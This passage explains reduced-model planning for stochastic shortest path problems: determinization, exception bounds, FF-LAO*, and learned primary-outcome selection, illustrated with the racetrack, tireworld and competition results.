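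With k = 0, extra time doesn't help once the planner has solved the reduced model. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore tried a variant that uses LRTDP's "solved" labels to raise k during execution. Before planning for a state s, it finds the lowest counter value j, starting from k, for which (s, j) is not yet solved, and plans for that pair. When it has to act, it uses the highest j for which (s, j) is solved. On the racetrack, this did no better than a well-chosen fixed bound, but they suggest it for problems where a good bound is not known.

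### Using a classical planner for part of the work

All of these methods use a general solver such as LAO* on the reduced model. In large competition problems, even a determinization with k = 0 is too big to solve optimally in reasonable time. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* therefore introduced FF-LAO*, the version of LAO* that calls FF. FF-LAO* needs a reduction with one primary outcome per action, so that the part of the model where the counter is 0 is a classical planning problem.

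FF-LAO* searches the states with j above 0 in the usual way. When it reaches a pair (s, 0), it gives FF a classical planning problem that starts at s. Suppose FF returns a plan of five actions that cost 1 each. FF-LAO* then stores the values 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the corresponding actions for the five states along the plan, and searches no further in that direction. If FF finds no plan, (s, 0) gets an infinite value. LAO* uses these values in its backups for the states with j above 0.

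At (ledge, 1), for example, LAO* evaluates crossing. A stall would lead to (ledge, 0), from which FF finds a plan of cost 1. A fall would lead to (fallen, 0), from which FF finds no plan. This makes the cost of crossing infinite (or large, if costs are capped), so FF-LAO* chooses the detour.

FF-LAO* also has a different replanning rule, under which the agent checks at each step whether the plan has an action for its current state s with the counter at k. It carries out that action if there is one, and otherwise stops and runs FF-LAO* again from (s, k). With k = 0 this is essentially FF-Replan. With a higher k, the agent never executes the actions that FF proposes, because those belong to pairs with the counter at 0. FF then only supplies estimates of what would happen after the exceptions, which influence the choice of action at (s, k).

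*Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* mentions two rules that take less computation. The agent could accept an action that the plan lists for s with any counter value, or count exceptions as before. The paper requires k instead, so that the agent always looks as far ahead as the bound allows.

### What the guarantee for FF-LAO* covers

Pineda and Zilberstein prove that FF-LAO* finds a proper policy for the reduced model in finite time, provided that one exists from (s₀, k) and that the heuristic is admissible. The proof looks at what each call to FF does to the rest of the search:

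- **If FF finds a plan**, the states along it become end points with fixed costs. FF's plans may be longer than necessary, so these costs may be too high but never too low. The estimates for all other states are therefore still lower bounds in the changed problem, and LAO* can solve it.
- **If FF finds no plan**, then none exists, because FF always finds a plan if there is one. No proper policy can pass through that state, and its infinite value makes LAO* go around it.

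The policy may not be optimal, even for the reduced model, because FF does not guarantee optimal plans. More importantly, the policy is proper in the reduced model but may not be in the real problem. With k = 0, crossing the ledge reaches the goal with probability 1 in the model, but the real robot falls 5.9% of the time.

Raising k can make the guarantee inapplicable. If there were no detour, the reduced model would still have a proper policy with k = 0 but not with k = 1, because it would then include the fall. The published experiments don't meet the guarantee's conditions either, because they used an inadmissible heuristic.

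Pineda and Zilberstein say that, as with nearly all replanning algorithms, little can be guaranteed about the quality of the plans on the real problem. Proposition 1 doesn't help because it assumes optimal solutions of the reduced model. They therefore estimate the performance of FF-LAO* by simulation, and they found that it could do very well on competition problems if they chose the primary outcomes and k carefully.

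The 2017 paper notes that a higher bound does not guarantee a better plan, but it gives no example. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes. Route A costs 1, and with probability 0.5 an exception adds 10, so its real average cost is 6. Route B costs 2, and with probability 0.5 an exception sends the robot into a side room. Leaving the room costs 1, and with probability 0.5 a second exception adds 100. Route B's real average cost is 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 100) = 27.5.

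| k | Route A appears to cost | Route B appears to cost | Chosen route | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | A | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.5 | B | 27.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 27.5 | A | 6 |

With k = 1, the planner counts the one thing that can go wrong on route A but only the first of the two things that can go wrong on route B. Replanning doesn't help, because once the robot is in the side room, it has only one way out.

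## How the kept outcomes and the bound affect cost and planning time

Pineda and Zilberstein measured the effect of l and k mainly on the racetrack, a standard test problem from reinforcement learning. A car has to get from a starting line to a finish line on a grid in as few moves as possible. The state is the car's position and its speed in each of the grid's two directions. On every move, the driver can raise each speed by one unit, lower it by one unit or leave it unchanged, so there are nine actions.

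The car may slip, so that its speed doesn't change, or its acceleration may be wrong in one of the two directions. In the larger of the two experiments, the probability of a slip was 0.1 and the probability of an acceleration error was 0.05. The racetrack has no dead ends, so a bad plan adds moves to the trip but never ends it.

### One primary outcome or two

In the first experiment k was 0, so only the choice of primary outcomes mattered. Pineda and Zilberstein sorted the nine actions into three groups, according to whether an action changes both speeds, one speed or neither, and made the same choice for every action in a group. They then compared the best possible determinization with the best possible model that has up to two primary outcomes per action, using the exact cost of continual replanning (V_cp). For comparison, they ran 1,000 simulations with all-outcomes determinization. The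 table gives the cost above that of an optimal plan:

| Track | States | Best with one outcome | Best with up to two | All-outcomes determinization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9.2% | 5.4% | 126.8% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28.2% | 7.4% | 118.6% |
| Large | 24,587 | 48.9% | 11.5% | 102.8% |

On the large track, any determinization that treats all the actions in a group alike has an excess cost of at least 48.9%. Keeping a second outcome removes about three quarters of that excess.

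All-outcomes determinization more than doubles the cost on every track because its plans can rely on the rare nudges that the car gets while keeping its speed. If the 0.05 probability of an error is split evenly between four directions, a nudge in the needed direction happens on average once in 80 tries. Replanning doesn't fix this because the new plan comes from the same model.

Pineda and Zilberstein acknowledge that assigning higher costs to unlikely outcomes would help. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux, who studied when replanning fails, described one way to do this in 2007. According to *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), they set the cost of each outcome to the negative logarithm of its probability. The intended acceleration, with a probability of 0.85, would then cost about 0.16, and a nudge in the same direction about 4.4. But a planner with these costs looks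 for the most probable path to the goal, which may not be the one with the fewest moves.

The all-outcomes model is still useful for estimating costs. A planner that can choose the outcome of each action never needs more moves than a driver who can't, so the cost in this model is a lower bound on the true cost. Pineda and Zilberstein used this bound as the admissible heuristic for the second experiment.

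### Raising the exception bound

The second experiment varied k from 0 to 3 on a track with 34,897 states and three alternative goals, G1, G2 and G3. An algorithm had chosen the primary outcomes on a much smaller track. With l = 1, it kept the most likely outcome of each action. With l = 2, it also kept slipping, but only for actions that change one speed. Each cell below gives the cost above optimal, followed by the total planning time in seconds, including replanning, averaged over 500 simulated trips:

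| Model | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l = 1, k = 0 | 19.5% (0.001) | 34.6% (0.001) | 19.2% (0.001) |
| l = 1, k = 1 | 2.4% (0.03) | 3.7% (0.14) | 3.5% (0.13) |
| l = 1, k = 2 | 1.0% (0.50) | 1.1% (1.31) | 1.5% (1.72) |
| l = 1, k = 3 | 0.4% (3.64) | 0.5% (4.87) | 0.8% (8.09) |
| l = 2, k = 0 | 14.5% (0.005) | 28.9% (0.002) | 20.5% (0.008) |
| l = 2, k = 1 | 2.0% (0.12) | 2.9% (0.15) | 2.6% (0.49) |
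| l = 2, k = 2 | 1.4% (1.98) | 1.3% (1.14) | 1.6% (5.31) |
| l = 2, k = 3 | 0.3% (7.29) | 0.3% (4.40) | 1.1% (18.50) |
| Full model | 0% (7.61) | 0% (8.24) | 0% (6.81) |

Most of the benefit comes from the first exception. For G2 with l = 1, raising k from 0 to 1 saves 4.63 moves per trip and adds 0.135 seconds of planning. Raising k to 2 saves another 0.39 moves and adds 1.2 seconds, and raising it to 3 saves another 0.09 moves and adds 3.6 seconds. With k = 1, all the costs are within 4% of optimal, and planning is 14 to 290 times faster than with the full model.

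For G3 with k = 3, planning takes longer than with the full model, and the resulting plan is still slightly worse than the optimal one.

The second primary outcome helps much less here than in the first experiment. With k = 0 it lowers the cost for G1 and G2 by about 5% of the optimal cost, but raises it slightly for G3. With k = 2 it raises the cost slightly for all three goals. Pineda and Zilberstein conclude that adding an outcome does not guarantee a better plan, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that, with the added outcome, the model still includes slips once the counter is at 0, but only for actions that change one speed and not for those that change both. The planner may therefore favour changing both speeds at once, although the real car can slip then too.

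Another difference is that Pineda and Zilberstein picked the best outcomes for each track in the first experiment, but reused outcomes from a smaller track in the second. In 2014, they had looked for the best outcomes on a track of almost the same size as the second experiment's, with 34,991 states. For its three goals, the best models with up to two outcomes cost 0.8%, 6.8% and 3.8% more than optimal, compared with 14.4%, 28.7% and 20.1% for the best determinizations. The tracks may not be identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a well-chosen second outcome can reduce cost nearly as much as an exception bound of 1, and that the bound makes up for a mediocre choice.

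### When planning takes time from driving

These costs leave out planning time. In the 2014 experiments, each move took one second, and any planning that delayed the car counted towards the total at the same rate. The totals for the three goals, which include the cost of stopping the car when k = 0, were:

| Method | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, LAO* | 19.28 | 17.85 | 21.93 |
| l = 1, k = 0 | 18.82 | 18.76 | 26.12 |
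| l = 2, k = 0 | 17.62 | 15.97 | 23.53 |
| l = 1, k = 1 | 14.58 | 13.78 | 18.91 |
| l = 2, k = 1 | 14.88 | 13.82 | 19.16 |

Determinization needed at most five milliseconds of planning per trip, but it did worse than the full model for two of the three goals because its plans were poor and the car had to stop after exceptions. With k = 1, the car always had an action ready, and the totals were within 4% of those for an optimal plan that took no time to compute. Keeping a second outcome slightly raised the total in this case because the extra planning time outweighed any improvement in the plan.

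The 2019 paper adds a test of the anytime version, in which the agent plans during every action and has to act when its time is up. Pineda and Zilberstein allowed between 0.05 and 6.4 seconds per action, doubling the time from one setting to the next, and averaged the results of 10,000 simulations for each setting. They used LRTDP, which gives better results than LAO* when interrupted early.

- **Up to 0.2 seconds per action**, the model with l = 1 and k = 1 was significantly better than all the others.
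- **From 0.8 seconds**, the models with l = 2, k = 1 and with l = 1, k = 2 had caught up with it. The latter was slightly ahead for G2 and G3, but not by a statistically significant margin.
- **From 3.2 seconds**, the full model became comparable. With less time it did much worse.

The models with k = 0 did not improve with extra time. How much the choice matters also depends on the goal. Pineda plots the costs on a scale from 16.0 to 16.8 moves for G1, but from 20.0 to 23.5 for G3.

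### The triangle tireworld

A bad plan on the racetrack wastes moves, but in the tireworld it can leave the car permanently stuck. The car may get a flat tyre each time it arrives at a location, and it can't move with a flat. Only some locations have a spare, so a flat anywhere else is a dead end.

FF-Replan with all-outcomes determinization succeeded more than 80% of the time on the 2006 competition's maps for an early version of this problem, which surprised Yoon and colleagues. They found that many of the maps didn't require a careful choice of route, and that the planner seemed to have been lucky on the others.

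On Little and Thiébaux's triangular maps, a car has to get from one corner to another. According to *Action Schema Networks* (2017), which uses these maps to test a neural network for planning, a map of size n has (n + 1)(2n + 1) locations, or 6 at size 1 and 231 at size 10. The direct route along one side takes 2n moves. The most reliable route follows the other two sides and takes 4n moves. It is also the only route with a spare tire at every stop, according to *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*.

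A move has two outcomes, so there are two determinizations. If the planner assumes that tyres never go flat, spares are irrelevant and it takes the direct way. If it assumes that every move causes a flat, the car can pass only through locations with spares, which leaves the long way round. An intact tyre is then the exception, and the car replans when it occurs. Pineda and Zilberstein tested both with k = 0, in 100 trials per map in 2014 and 50 in 2019. The last column is a calculation explained below:

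| Map | "Always flat", 2014 and 2019 | "Never flat", 2014 | "Never flat", 2019 | "Never flat", calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P01 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| P02 | 100% | 15% | 20% | 22% |
| P03 | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| P04 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| P05 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

On the five larger maps, the car never reached the goal under the "never flat" assumption. Under "always flat" it reached the goal every time, except in 2019 on the largest map, P10, where it succeeded in 28 of 50 trials and the planner ran out of time in the other 22.

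The 2019 paper first gives the probability of a flat as 60%, but then says that the tyre stays intact with a probability of 60%, which implies 40% for a flat. The code listing in the 2014 paper uses 40%, as did the 2006 tireworld, according to *Probabilistic Relational Planning with First Order Decision Diagrams* (2014). The results also suggest 40%. If P01 to P10 are maps of sizes 1 to 10 and the direct way has no spares, the car must get through 2n − 1 stops without a flat. The chance of that is 0.6 to the power 2n − 1, which gives the last column. If the probability of a flat were 60%, the figure for P01 would be 40%, but the observed figure is 60%.

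The "always flat" model is very inaccurate as a forecast. On a map of size 10, the chance of a flat on all 40 moves of the long route is about 10⁻¹⁶. The model still produces the optimal plan on a map of any size, because it rules out every route that could strand the car. Little and Thiébaux called problems like this "probabilistically interesting", meaning that a planner does worse when it determinizes them because it loses crucial information. Their conditions include a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing a different action. The triangle meets those conditions, but a planner can still solve it with the right determinization.

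A higher exception bound should also fix the "never flat" model, although Pineda and Zilberstein didn't report such a test. With k = 1, the planner considers the first flat wherever it might happen, so it avoids stops without spares. After a flat, the counter is at 0, but the next action is to fit the spare. The agent can compute a new plan while it does this, so it has an exception available again before it drives on. However, the higher bound makes the search larger, and LAO* was already running out of time on P10 with k = 0.

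*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) still includes the triangle as a problem in which planners must prepare for unlikely failures that they can't undo. But the probability of a flat tyre is 0.4, so success on these maps shows little about whether a planner can cope with rare disasters.

### Two simple rules for choosing outcomes

The obvious rule is to keep the most likely outcome. This is reasonable on the racetrack, where the algorithm that picked the primary outcomes for l = 1 chose the same ones. In the triangle tireworld with a 0.4 probability of a flat tire, the rule produces the "never flat" model, which fails on all but the smallest maps.

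In the 2008 competition's version, a flat has a probability of exactly 0.5, so the rule doesn't determine which outcome to keep. The version of FF-Replan that Pineda and Zilberstein tested reached the goal in every trial because it happened to keep the flat. They note that keeping the other outcome would have made the success rate much lower.

Little and Thiébaux also devised a minimal example where the rule fails. Someone is stuck on a roof and can either call for help, which is certain to work, or climb down, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The most likely outcome of climbing is a safe landing, so a planner that keeps only this outcome treats climbing as safe.

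The opposite rule is to keep the worst outcome. This works on the roof and in the tireworld, but Pineda and Zilberstein say, without giving figures, that it would do badly on the racetrack. If slipping is the worst outcome of trying to speed up, the accelerator does nothing in the model, so the planner can't use it to get the car moving.

Even in the tireworld, keeping the worst outcome works only because flats are common. Take a map of size 10, where each move costs 1 and the cost cap D is 500. If the probability of a flat were 0.0001, the direct way would carry a 0.19% risk of getting stranded, and its expected cost would be about 21, compared with 40 for the long way round. A planner that keeps the worst outcome would still take the long way. The direct way is better only when the probability of a flat is below roughly 0.002. Neither rule gives this threshold, because the first ignores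 how bad an outcome is and the second ignores how likely it is.

Both rules fail in the air travel problem, called zenotravel in the competitions. The steps that complete an action there succeed with probabilities between 1/25 and 1/2. Failure is the worst outcome of these steps and also the most likely, except at 1/2, where success is equally likely. Both rules therefore discard the successes needed to reach the goal. On ten of these problems from the 2008 competition, FF-Replan with most-likely-outcome determinization failed in almost every trial.

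In 2014, Pineda and Zilberstein found that keeping the least likely outcome of every action worked better in zenotravel, while keeping the most likely one worked better in blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks and sometimes drops them. Yoon and colleagues mention another option, keeping the outcome that makes the most new facts true. They add that for any such rule, it is easy to design a problem on which the planner will do badly.

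## Learning primary outcomes from small problems

No simple rule keeps the right outcomes in every problem, so Pineda and Zilberstein wrote two programs that choose them by trial. Each program compares reduced models on a small problem, judging each by how well an agent that replans with it does in the full version of that problem. The agent then uses the best model on larger problems with the same actions. Planning researchers call such a family of problems a domain and its members instances. For example, all the triangular tireworld maps are instances of one domain.

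### Choosing a set of outcomes

Let E be the set of all outcomes of all actions. Choosing the primary outcomes means choosing a subset E_M of E. For a given exception bound k and a limit of l primary outcomes per action, the task is to

minimize V_cp(s₀, k) over all E_M ⊆ E, with 1 ≤ |E_M ∩ outcomes(a)| ≤ l for every action a.

V_cp is the actual average cost of continual replanning, so predicting low costs does not improve a model's score if the agent fails to achieve them.

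The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of actions. Eight actions with four outcomes each have 4⁸ = 65,536 determinizations. If each action may keep one or two outcomes, it has ten options, which makes 10⁸ candidates. A greedy search avoids trying them all by making the best single change at each step and never undoing it.

For some problems, greedy search comes with a guarantee. The key condition is that the function f to be maximized is submodular, which means that an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing it:

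f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y) whenever X ⊆ Y and e is not in Y.

For example, the fourth smoke detector in a house adds less safety than the first. If adding an item also never lowers f, a greedy search that adds items one by one achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain for a given number of items. Here f would be −V_cp, because a lower cost is better.

Pineda and Zilberstein show that −V_cp is not submodular. In their counterexample, an agent chooses once between actions A and B, which both cost 1. After A, the rest of the trip costs 100 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.9. After B, it costs 95 or 5 with equal probability. The real average costs are

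A: 1 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 20

B: 1 + 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 5 = 51

If we name each outcome after its action and remaining cost, four of the possible models with k = 0 are:

| Primary outcomes | A appears to cost | B appears to cost | Choice | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, B5 | 101 | 6 | B | 51 |
| A100, B5, A10 | 20 | 6 | B | 51 |
| A100, B5, B95 | 101 | 51 | B | 51 |
| A100, B5, B95, A10 | 20 | 51 | A | 20 |

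Adding A10 to the model in the first row saves nothing. Adding it to the larger model in the third row saves 31, so the same outcome is worth more in the larger set. A correct estimate for A is useless as long as B looks cheaper than it is. (The 2019 paper gives A's cost as 19, which leaves out the cost of the action itself. The saving of 31 in the same line requires 20. Pineda repeats the slip in his dissertation.)

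If a greedy search started from A100 and B5 and added one outcome at a time, neither addition would help on its own, although the two together reduce the cost from 51 to 20. Adding an outcome can also make things worse, as it did for one of the goals on the racetrack. The usual guarantee therefore doesn't apply, though a greedy search may still work well in practice.

### GREEDY-LEARN

The first program, GREEDY-LEARN, removes outcomes instead of adding them:

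1. Make every outcome primary, which gives the full model, and compute its cost.
2. For each primary outcome, build the model without it. Reject that model if any of its states is a dead end. Otherwise, compute its V_cp.
3. Remove the outcome whose loss leads to the lowest V_cp.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Stop when every further removal would create a dead end, or when no action has more than l primary outcomes and the cost has risen above that of the full model by more than a tolerance τ.

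In the counterexample with l = 1 and k = 0, the program starts at a cost of 20. Removing A10 or B95 would raise the cost to 51, while removing A100 or B5 would not change it. The program therefore removes A100 and B5 over two rounds, leaving only A10 and B95. A then appears to cost 11 and B 96, so the agent takes A, which is optimal. Keeping only the better outcome of each action, or only the worse one, would have led the agent to B.

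In the example of eight actions with 32 outcomes in total, GREEDY-LEARN evaluates at most 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 models. But each evaluation requires a plan for every state of the reduced model, so the program runs on a small instance.

The stopping rule in step 4 follows the paper's pseudocode. The paper's prose describes a different rule, which stops removing outcomes as soon as either limit is reached, even if some action still has more than l outcomes. The pseudocode checks the cost only after a removal, so the final model can be one removal past the tolerance.

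### Testing for dead ends

Removing outcomes can create dead ends that the real problem doesn't have. For example, if stalling is the ledge robot's only primary outcome, the robot never gets across in the model once the exceptions run out. GREEDY-LEARN has to reject such models because it can't compute a finite V_cp for them.

Its test uses strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of states in which every state can reach every other. The program adds an artificial start state that can lead to any state of the reduced model, and links every goal back to this state. It then ignores the probabilities, treats each possible outcome as an arrow from one state to another, and finds the components with a standard graph algorithm.

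If there are no dead ends, every state has a path to a goal, from there to the artificial start, and from there to every other state, so all the states form a single component. A dead end has no path back to the artificial start, so it belongs to a different component. The model therefore has a dead end exactly when it has more than one component. The program uses an artificial start instead of the real one because V_cp requires a plan for every state.

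This test has two consequences that Pineda and Zilberstein don't mention. Because it includes the pairs with the counter at 0, the primary outcomes alone must provide a path to the goal from every state, and raising k can't make up for a missing path. If the real problem has a dead end, such as the foot of the ledge, every reduced model fails the test. As published, GREEDY-LEARN therefore works only for problems in which the agent can always recover. A cap on costs would remove this restriction, but the published experiments all use the racetrack, which has no dead ends.

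To choose the outcomes for their second racetrack experiment, Pineda and Zilberstein ran the program with k = 0 on a track with 1,367 states. With l = 2, the program kept removing outcomes until it reached a determinization. The determinization's cost was still within the tolerance, so they went back to the last model in which some action had two primary outcomes.

They set τ to 1.05. In the pseudocode's formula, this allows the cost to rise by 105%, but they may have meant a ratio of 1.05, which allows a rise of 5%. If so, the results only partly carried over to the larger track, where the same determinization led to costs between 19% and 35% above optimal.

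### LEARNING-DET

*Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* introduced the second program, LEARNING-DET, which looks only for a determinization and tries every possible one. Trying them all is feasible because the program works on action schemas, the templates from which a planner builds individual actions. "Drive from x to y" is one schema, however many places the map contains. The tireworld has two determinizations at this level, and a domain with five uncertain schemas of two outcomes each has 2⁵ = 32.

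For each determinization, the program simulates a replanning agent many times on a small instance, with outcomes drawn from the full model. It estimates how often the agent reaches the goal and at what average cost. It selects the determinization with the highest success rate and uses average cost only to break ties. If the agent always reaches the goal with one determinization at an average cost of 40, and reaches it 98% of the time with another at an average cost of 20, the program selects the first.

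Many determinizations make the goal unreachable, in which case FF-LAO* might never finish. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore cap all costs at D = 500. They acknowledge that the cap influences the planner's decisions and hides the true effect of dead ends. But the program compares success rates before costs, so the choice between determinizations doesn't depend directly on D.

### What a small instance can teach

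Both programs rely on the assumption that the outcomes that work best on a small instance also work best on large ones. Pineda and Zilberstein call it strong, but say that it held in their experiments. Their main example is the "always flat" model of the triangle tireworld, which suits maps of any size.

Someone also has to supply the small instance. In the planning competitions this is easy, because the organisers usually number the problems by size or difficulty. For other domains, *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* suggests comparing problems by the number of basic facts needed to describe a state, or generating small problems automatically from the domain description, which it leaves to future work.

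### Results on the 2008 competition problems

Pineda and Zilberstein tested LEARNING-DET on the first ten problems in each of four domains from the 2008 planning competition. The program learned from the first problem of each domain, with k = 0. Learning and then solving that problem took about two minutes at most. FF-LAO* then used the learned determinization on all ten problems, and had twenty minutes to complete fifty rounds of each. The other planners in the comparison were:

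- **FF-Replan**, once with the most likely outcome of each action and once with all outcomes;
- **RFF**, the winner of the 2008 competition, which uses FF to extend its plan until the probability of leaving the states it covers is below a threshold, here 0.2;
- **SSiPP**, which repeatedly solves a smaller problem containing only the states within a few steps of the current one, here three.

The probabilities in the second column are those of the kept outcomes in the full model. Each domain had 500 rounds in total.

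| Domain | Learned determinization | k | Rounds solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle tireworld | Every move causes a flat tyre (0.5) | 0 | All 500 for FF-LAO* and for FF-Replan with most likely outcomes |
| Blocksworld | "Pick up" and "put tower on block" fail (0.25 and 0.9), and the other three uncertain actions succeed (0.75, 0.75 and 0.1) | 0 | All 500 for every planner |
| Zenotravel | All five steps that complete an action succeed (1/2, 1/4, 1/7, 1/15 and 1/25) | 0 | All 500 for FF-LAO* and for FF-Replan with all outcomes; almost none for the others |
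| Exploding blocks | Blocks explode on the table (0.4) but not on other blocks (0.9) | 3 | FF-LAO* 252, SSiPP 250, FF-Replan with all outcomes 200, FF-Replan with most likely outcomes 187, RFF 187 |

In the tireworld, RFF ran out of time on the three largest maps, and the success rates of SSiPP and of FF-Replan with all outcomes fell quickly as the maps grew.

The learned models follow no common rule. The tireworld model is pessimistic and the zenotravel model is optimistic, even though one of the successes it relies on has a probability of only 1/25. This optimism is harmless because a failed step in zenotravel only wastes time.

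In each of the first three domains, at least one version of FF-Replan did as well as FF-LAO*. But neither version did well in all three, and keeping the most likely outcomes worked in the tireworld only because of a lucky tie-break. LEARNING-DET found a suitable determinization in all three without anyone having to know which kind each domain needed. Blocksworld adds little evidence, since every planner solved every round.

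Pineda and Zilberstein also compared FF-LAO* with published results for FF-H+, a planner that samples many possible futures and solves each one with FF. FF-LAO* solved 1,078 of 1,200 rounds with twenty minutes per problem, while FF-H+ had solved at most 1,084 with thirty minutes. Pineda and Zilberstein couldn't obtain the code for FF-H+, so the two planners did not run under the same conditions.

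### Exploding blocks in detail

A live block explodes with probability 0.4 when the robot arm puts it on the table and 0.1 when the arm puts it on another block. The domain has four determinizations, since the model can include or omit each kind of explosion. The determinization that keeps the most likely outcomes omits both.

LEARNING-DET kept the outcome in which a block explodes on the table and dropped the rarer one in which it explodes on another block. According to Pineda and Zilberstein, this makes the planner more likely to put blocks on top of blocks already on the table, which is less risky.

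However, with k = 0 the agent solved any rounds on only three of the ten problems, so it solved at most 150 rounds. FF-Replan with the most likely outcomes solved 187. Since the two planners work in much the same way when k = 0, the difference probably comes from the determinization. LEARNING-DET had also evaluated the most-likely-outcome model and ranked it lower on the first problem, but that model did better in total across the ten problems than the one LEARNING-DET chose. Pineda and Zilberstein don't discuss this, but it is evidence against the assumption that the best choice on a small instance is also the best on larger ones.

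A likely reason is that in the learned model, the first live block to touch the table always destroys it, so FF finds no plan for a problem that requires putting two live blocks on the table. The first problem may not have required this.

Raising k helps because the planner can consider up to k exceptions, and a block that lands on the table without exploding counts as one. FF-LAO* solved 214 rounds with k = 1 and 252 with k = 3. Pineda and Zilberstein conclude that even a learned determinization may not be enough without some reasoning about probabilities.

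The margin over SSiPP is only two rounds out of 500, which chance could easily explain. FF-LAO* also had an advantage, because Pineda and Zilberstein ran it with every k from 0 to 3 and reported the best result for each domain, whereas the other planners' settings came from earlier publications.

### Later work

Several later systems choose a determinization in advance instead of learning one. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses the all-outcomes model to find landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must achieve at some point. Any landmark of that model is also a landmark of the original problem, so the landmarks remain valid even though the model ignores probabilities. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) uses the same model to guide a robot's exploration, but penalizes unlikely outcomes so that the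 robot's plans don't rely on them.

*POrTAL* (2025) describes a planner that builds on FF-Replan's approach, and gives an example of how keeping only the most likely outcome can cause a detour. A robot is looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table, which is on the way. FF-Replan generally sends the robot straight to the desk and has to send it back if the cup isn't there, which it could have avoided by having the robot check the table as it passed.

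In *DeepSym* (2020), a robot learns the effects of its actions from experience. If an action has one effect with probability 0.91 and another with 0.09, the deterministic version of the model keeps only the first. Plans from this version succeeded about as often as plans from the probabilistic version when the learned rules were accurate, but when the rules were inaccurate, the probabilities helped compensate for the errors.

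Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, take a different approach. They always keep the outcome that the robot intends, but change the cost of each action to account for the outcomes they drop. If σ(s,a) is the intended next state, the corrected cost is

w(s,a) = C(s,a) + Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′) − V(σ(s,a)).

For the delivery robot's ramp, the true average total is 4 and the rest of the trip from the hall costs 2, so the corrected cost is 4 − 2 = 2. A planner that models only the hall outcome then gets the right total, 2 + 2 = 4, instead of 3. If the slip leads to the foot of a staircase and D is 500, the corrected cost is 50.8, and the planner avoids the ramp even though its model leaves out the fall.

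Arief and colleagues prove that if no corrected cost is negative, Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, returns an optimal policy. The correction depends on the values V, which are unknown at first. Their program, DORA, therefore starts by guessing them, calculates the corrected costs, runs Dijkstra's algorithm, and uses the resulting distances to improve the guess. It also learns the cost of each step from experience.

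In a simulated warehouse test of DORA, the robot could drive through an area with people in it or take a detour. Any contact ended the trip. Over 800 trips, the expected number of contacts was 12.7 with the correction and 219.4 without it. The total cost exceeded that of an optimal policy by 203 with the correction and 4,806 without it. A version of value iteration that had the exact probabilities matched DORA on both measures, but needed about eleven times as much computation for planning.

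DORA simplifies the search, but someone still has to describe the dropped outcomes by providing the probability of a slip, where a slip would take the robot and how bad a collision is. Arief and colleagues also point out that they tested it only on grid maps. They add that their guarantee for learning applies to a version that repeats the correction until the values settle, whereas the tested program stops after three rounds.

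GREEDY-LEARN and LEARNING-DET are also limited because they choose each action's primary outcomes once for the whole domain. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) notes that reduced models typically apply a single selection rule throughout, and so can't add detail only where it matters. If a robot uses the same "step" action on a ledge and in a corridor, and a stumble is fatal only on the ledge, these programs must either keep the stumble in both places or drop it in both.

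## Choosing a simplification separately for each state

The definition of a reduced model allows a different simplification in each state. A planner could keep the stumble outcome on the ledge and drop it in the corridor, if it had a way to identify where the detail is needed. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy (2018) proposed a framework for such mixed models in *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models*. In their example, a robot driving through a building may do well with a simple model in open areas but may need a more informative one, or even the full model, to get through a narrow corridor reliably.

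### Principles, portfolios and selectors

An outcome selection principle is a rule that decides how many outcomes of an action in a given state enter the reduced model, and which ones. It also determines their new probabilities, which Saisubramanian and colleagues get by renormalizing. For the ledge robot's step, three possible principles give these probabilities:

| Principle | Moves ahead | Stalls | Falls |
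|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most likely outcome | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the two most likely outcomes | 0.842 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Keep all outcomes | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A portfolio is a finite set of at least two such principles, Z = {ρ₁, …, ρₙ}. A model selector Φ assigns one principle from the portfolio to each pair of a state and an action. The reduced model then takes its transition probabilities from the assigned principle:

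T′(s′|s,a) = T_ρ(s′|s,a), where ρ = Φ(s,a).

For the robot, Φ could assign "keep the most likely outcome" to a step in the corridor and "keep all outcomes" to the same step on the ledge. If Φ assigns the same principle everywhere, the result is an ordinary reduced model. A mixed model is still a stochastic shortest path problem, so LAO* and similar algorithms can solve it. The mixed model has no exception counter, and the agent replans whenever an omitted outcome leads to a state that the plan doesn't cover.

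Most of the published work uses the simplest kind of mixture, the 0/1 reduced model, which keeps either one outcome or all outcomes for each state and action. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if the original problem has a proper policy, some 0/1 model guarantees that the agent reaches the goal. This guarantee is weak because a selector can satisfy it by keeping all outcomes everywhere, which reproduces the full model. Finding a selector that keeps the necessary detail and little else is harder.

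### The cost of finding a good selector

Two principles, 100 states and four actions per state give 2⁴⁰⁰ possible selectors, or about 10¹²⁰. The worst-case bounds in the 2018 paper are much lower because they count the work of judging each state-action pair separately.

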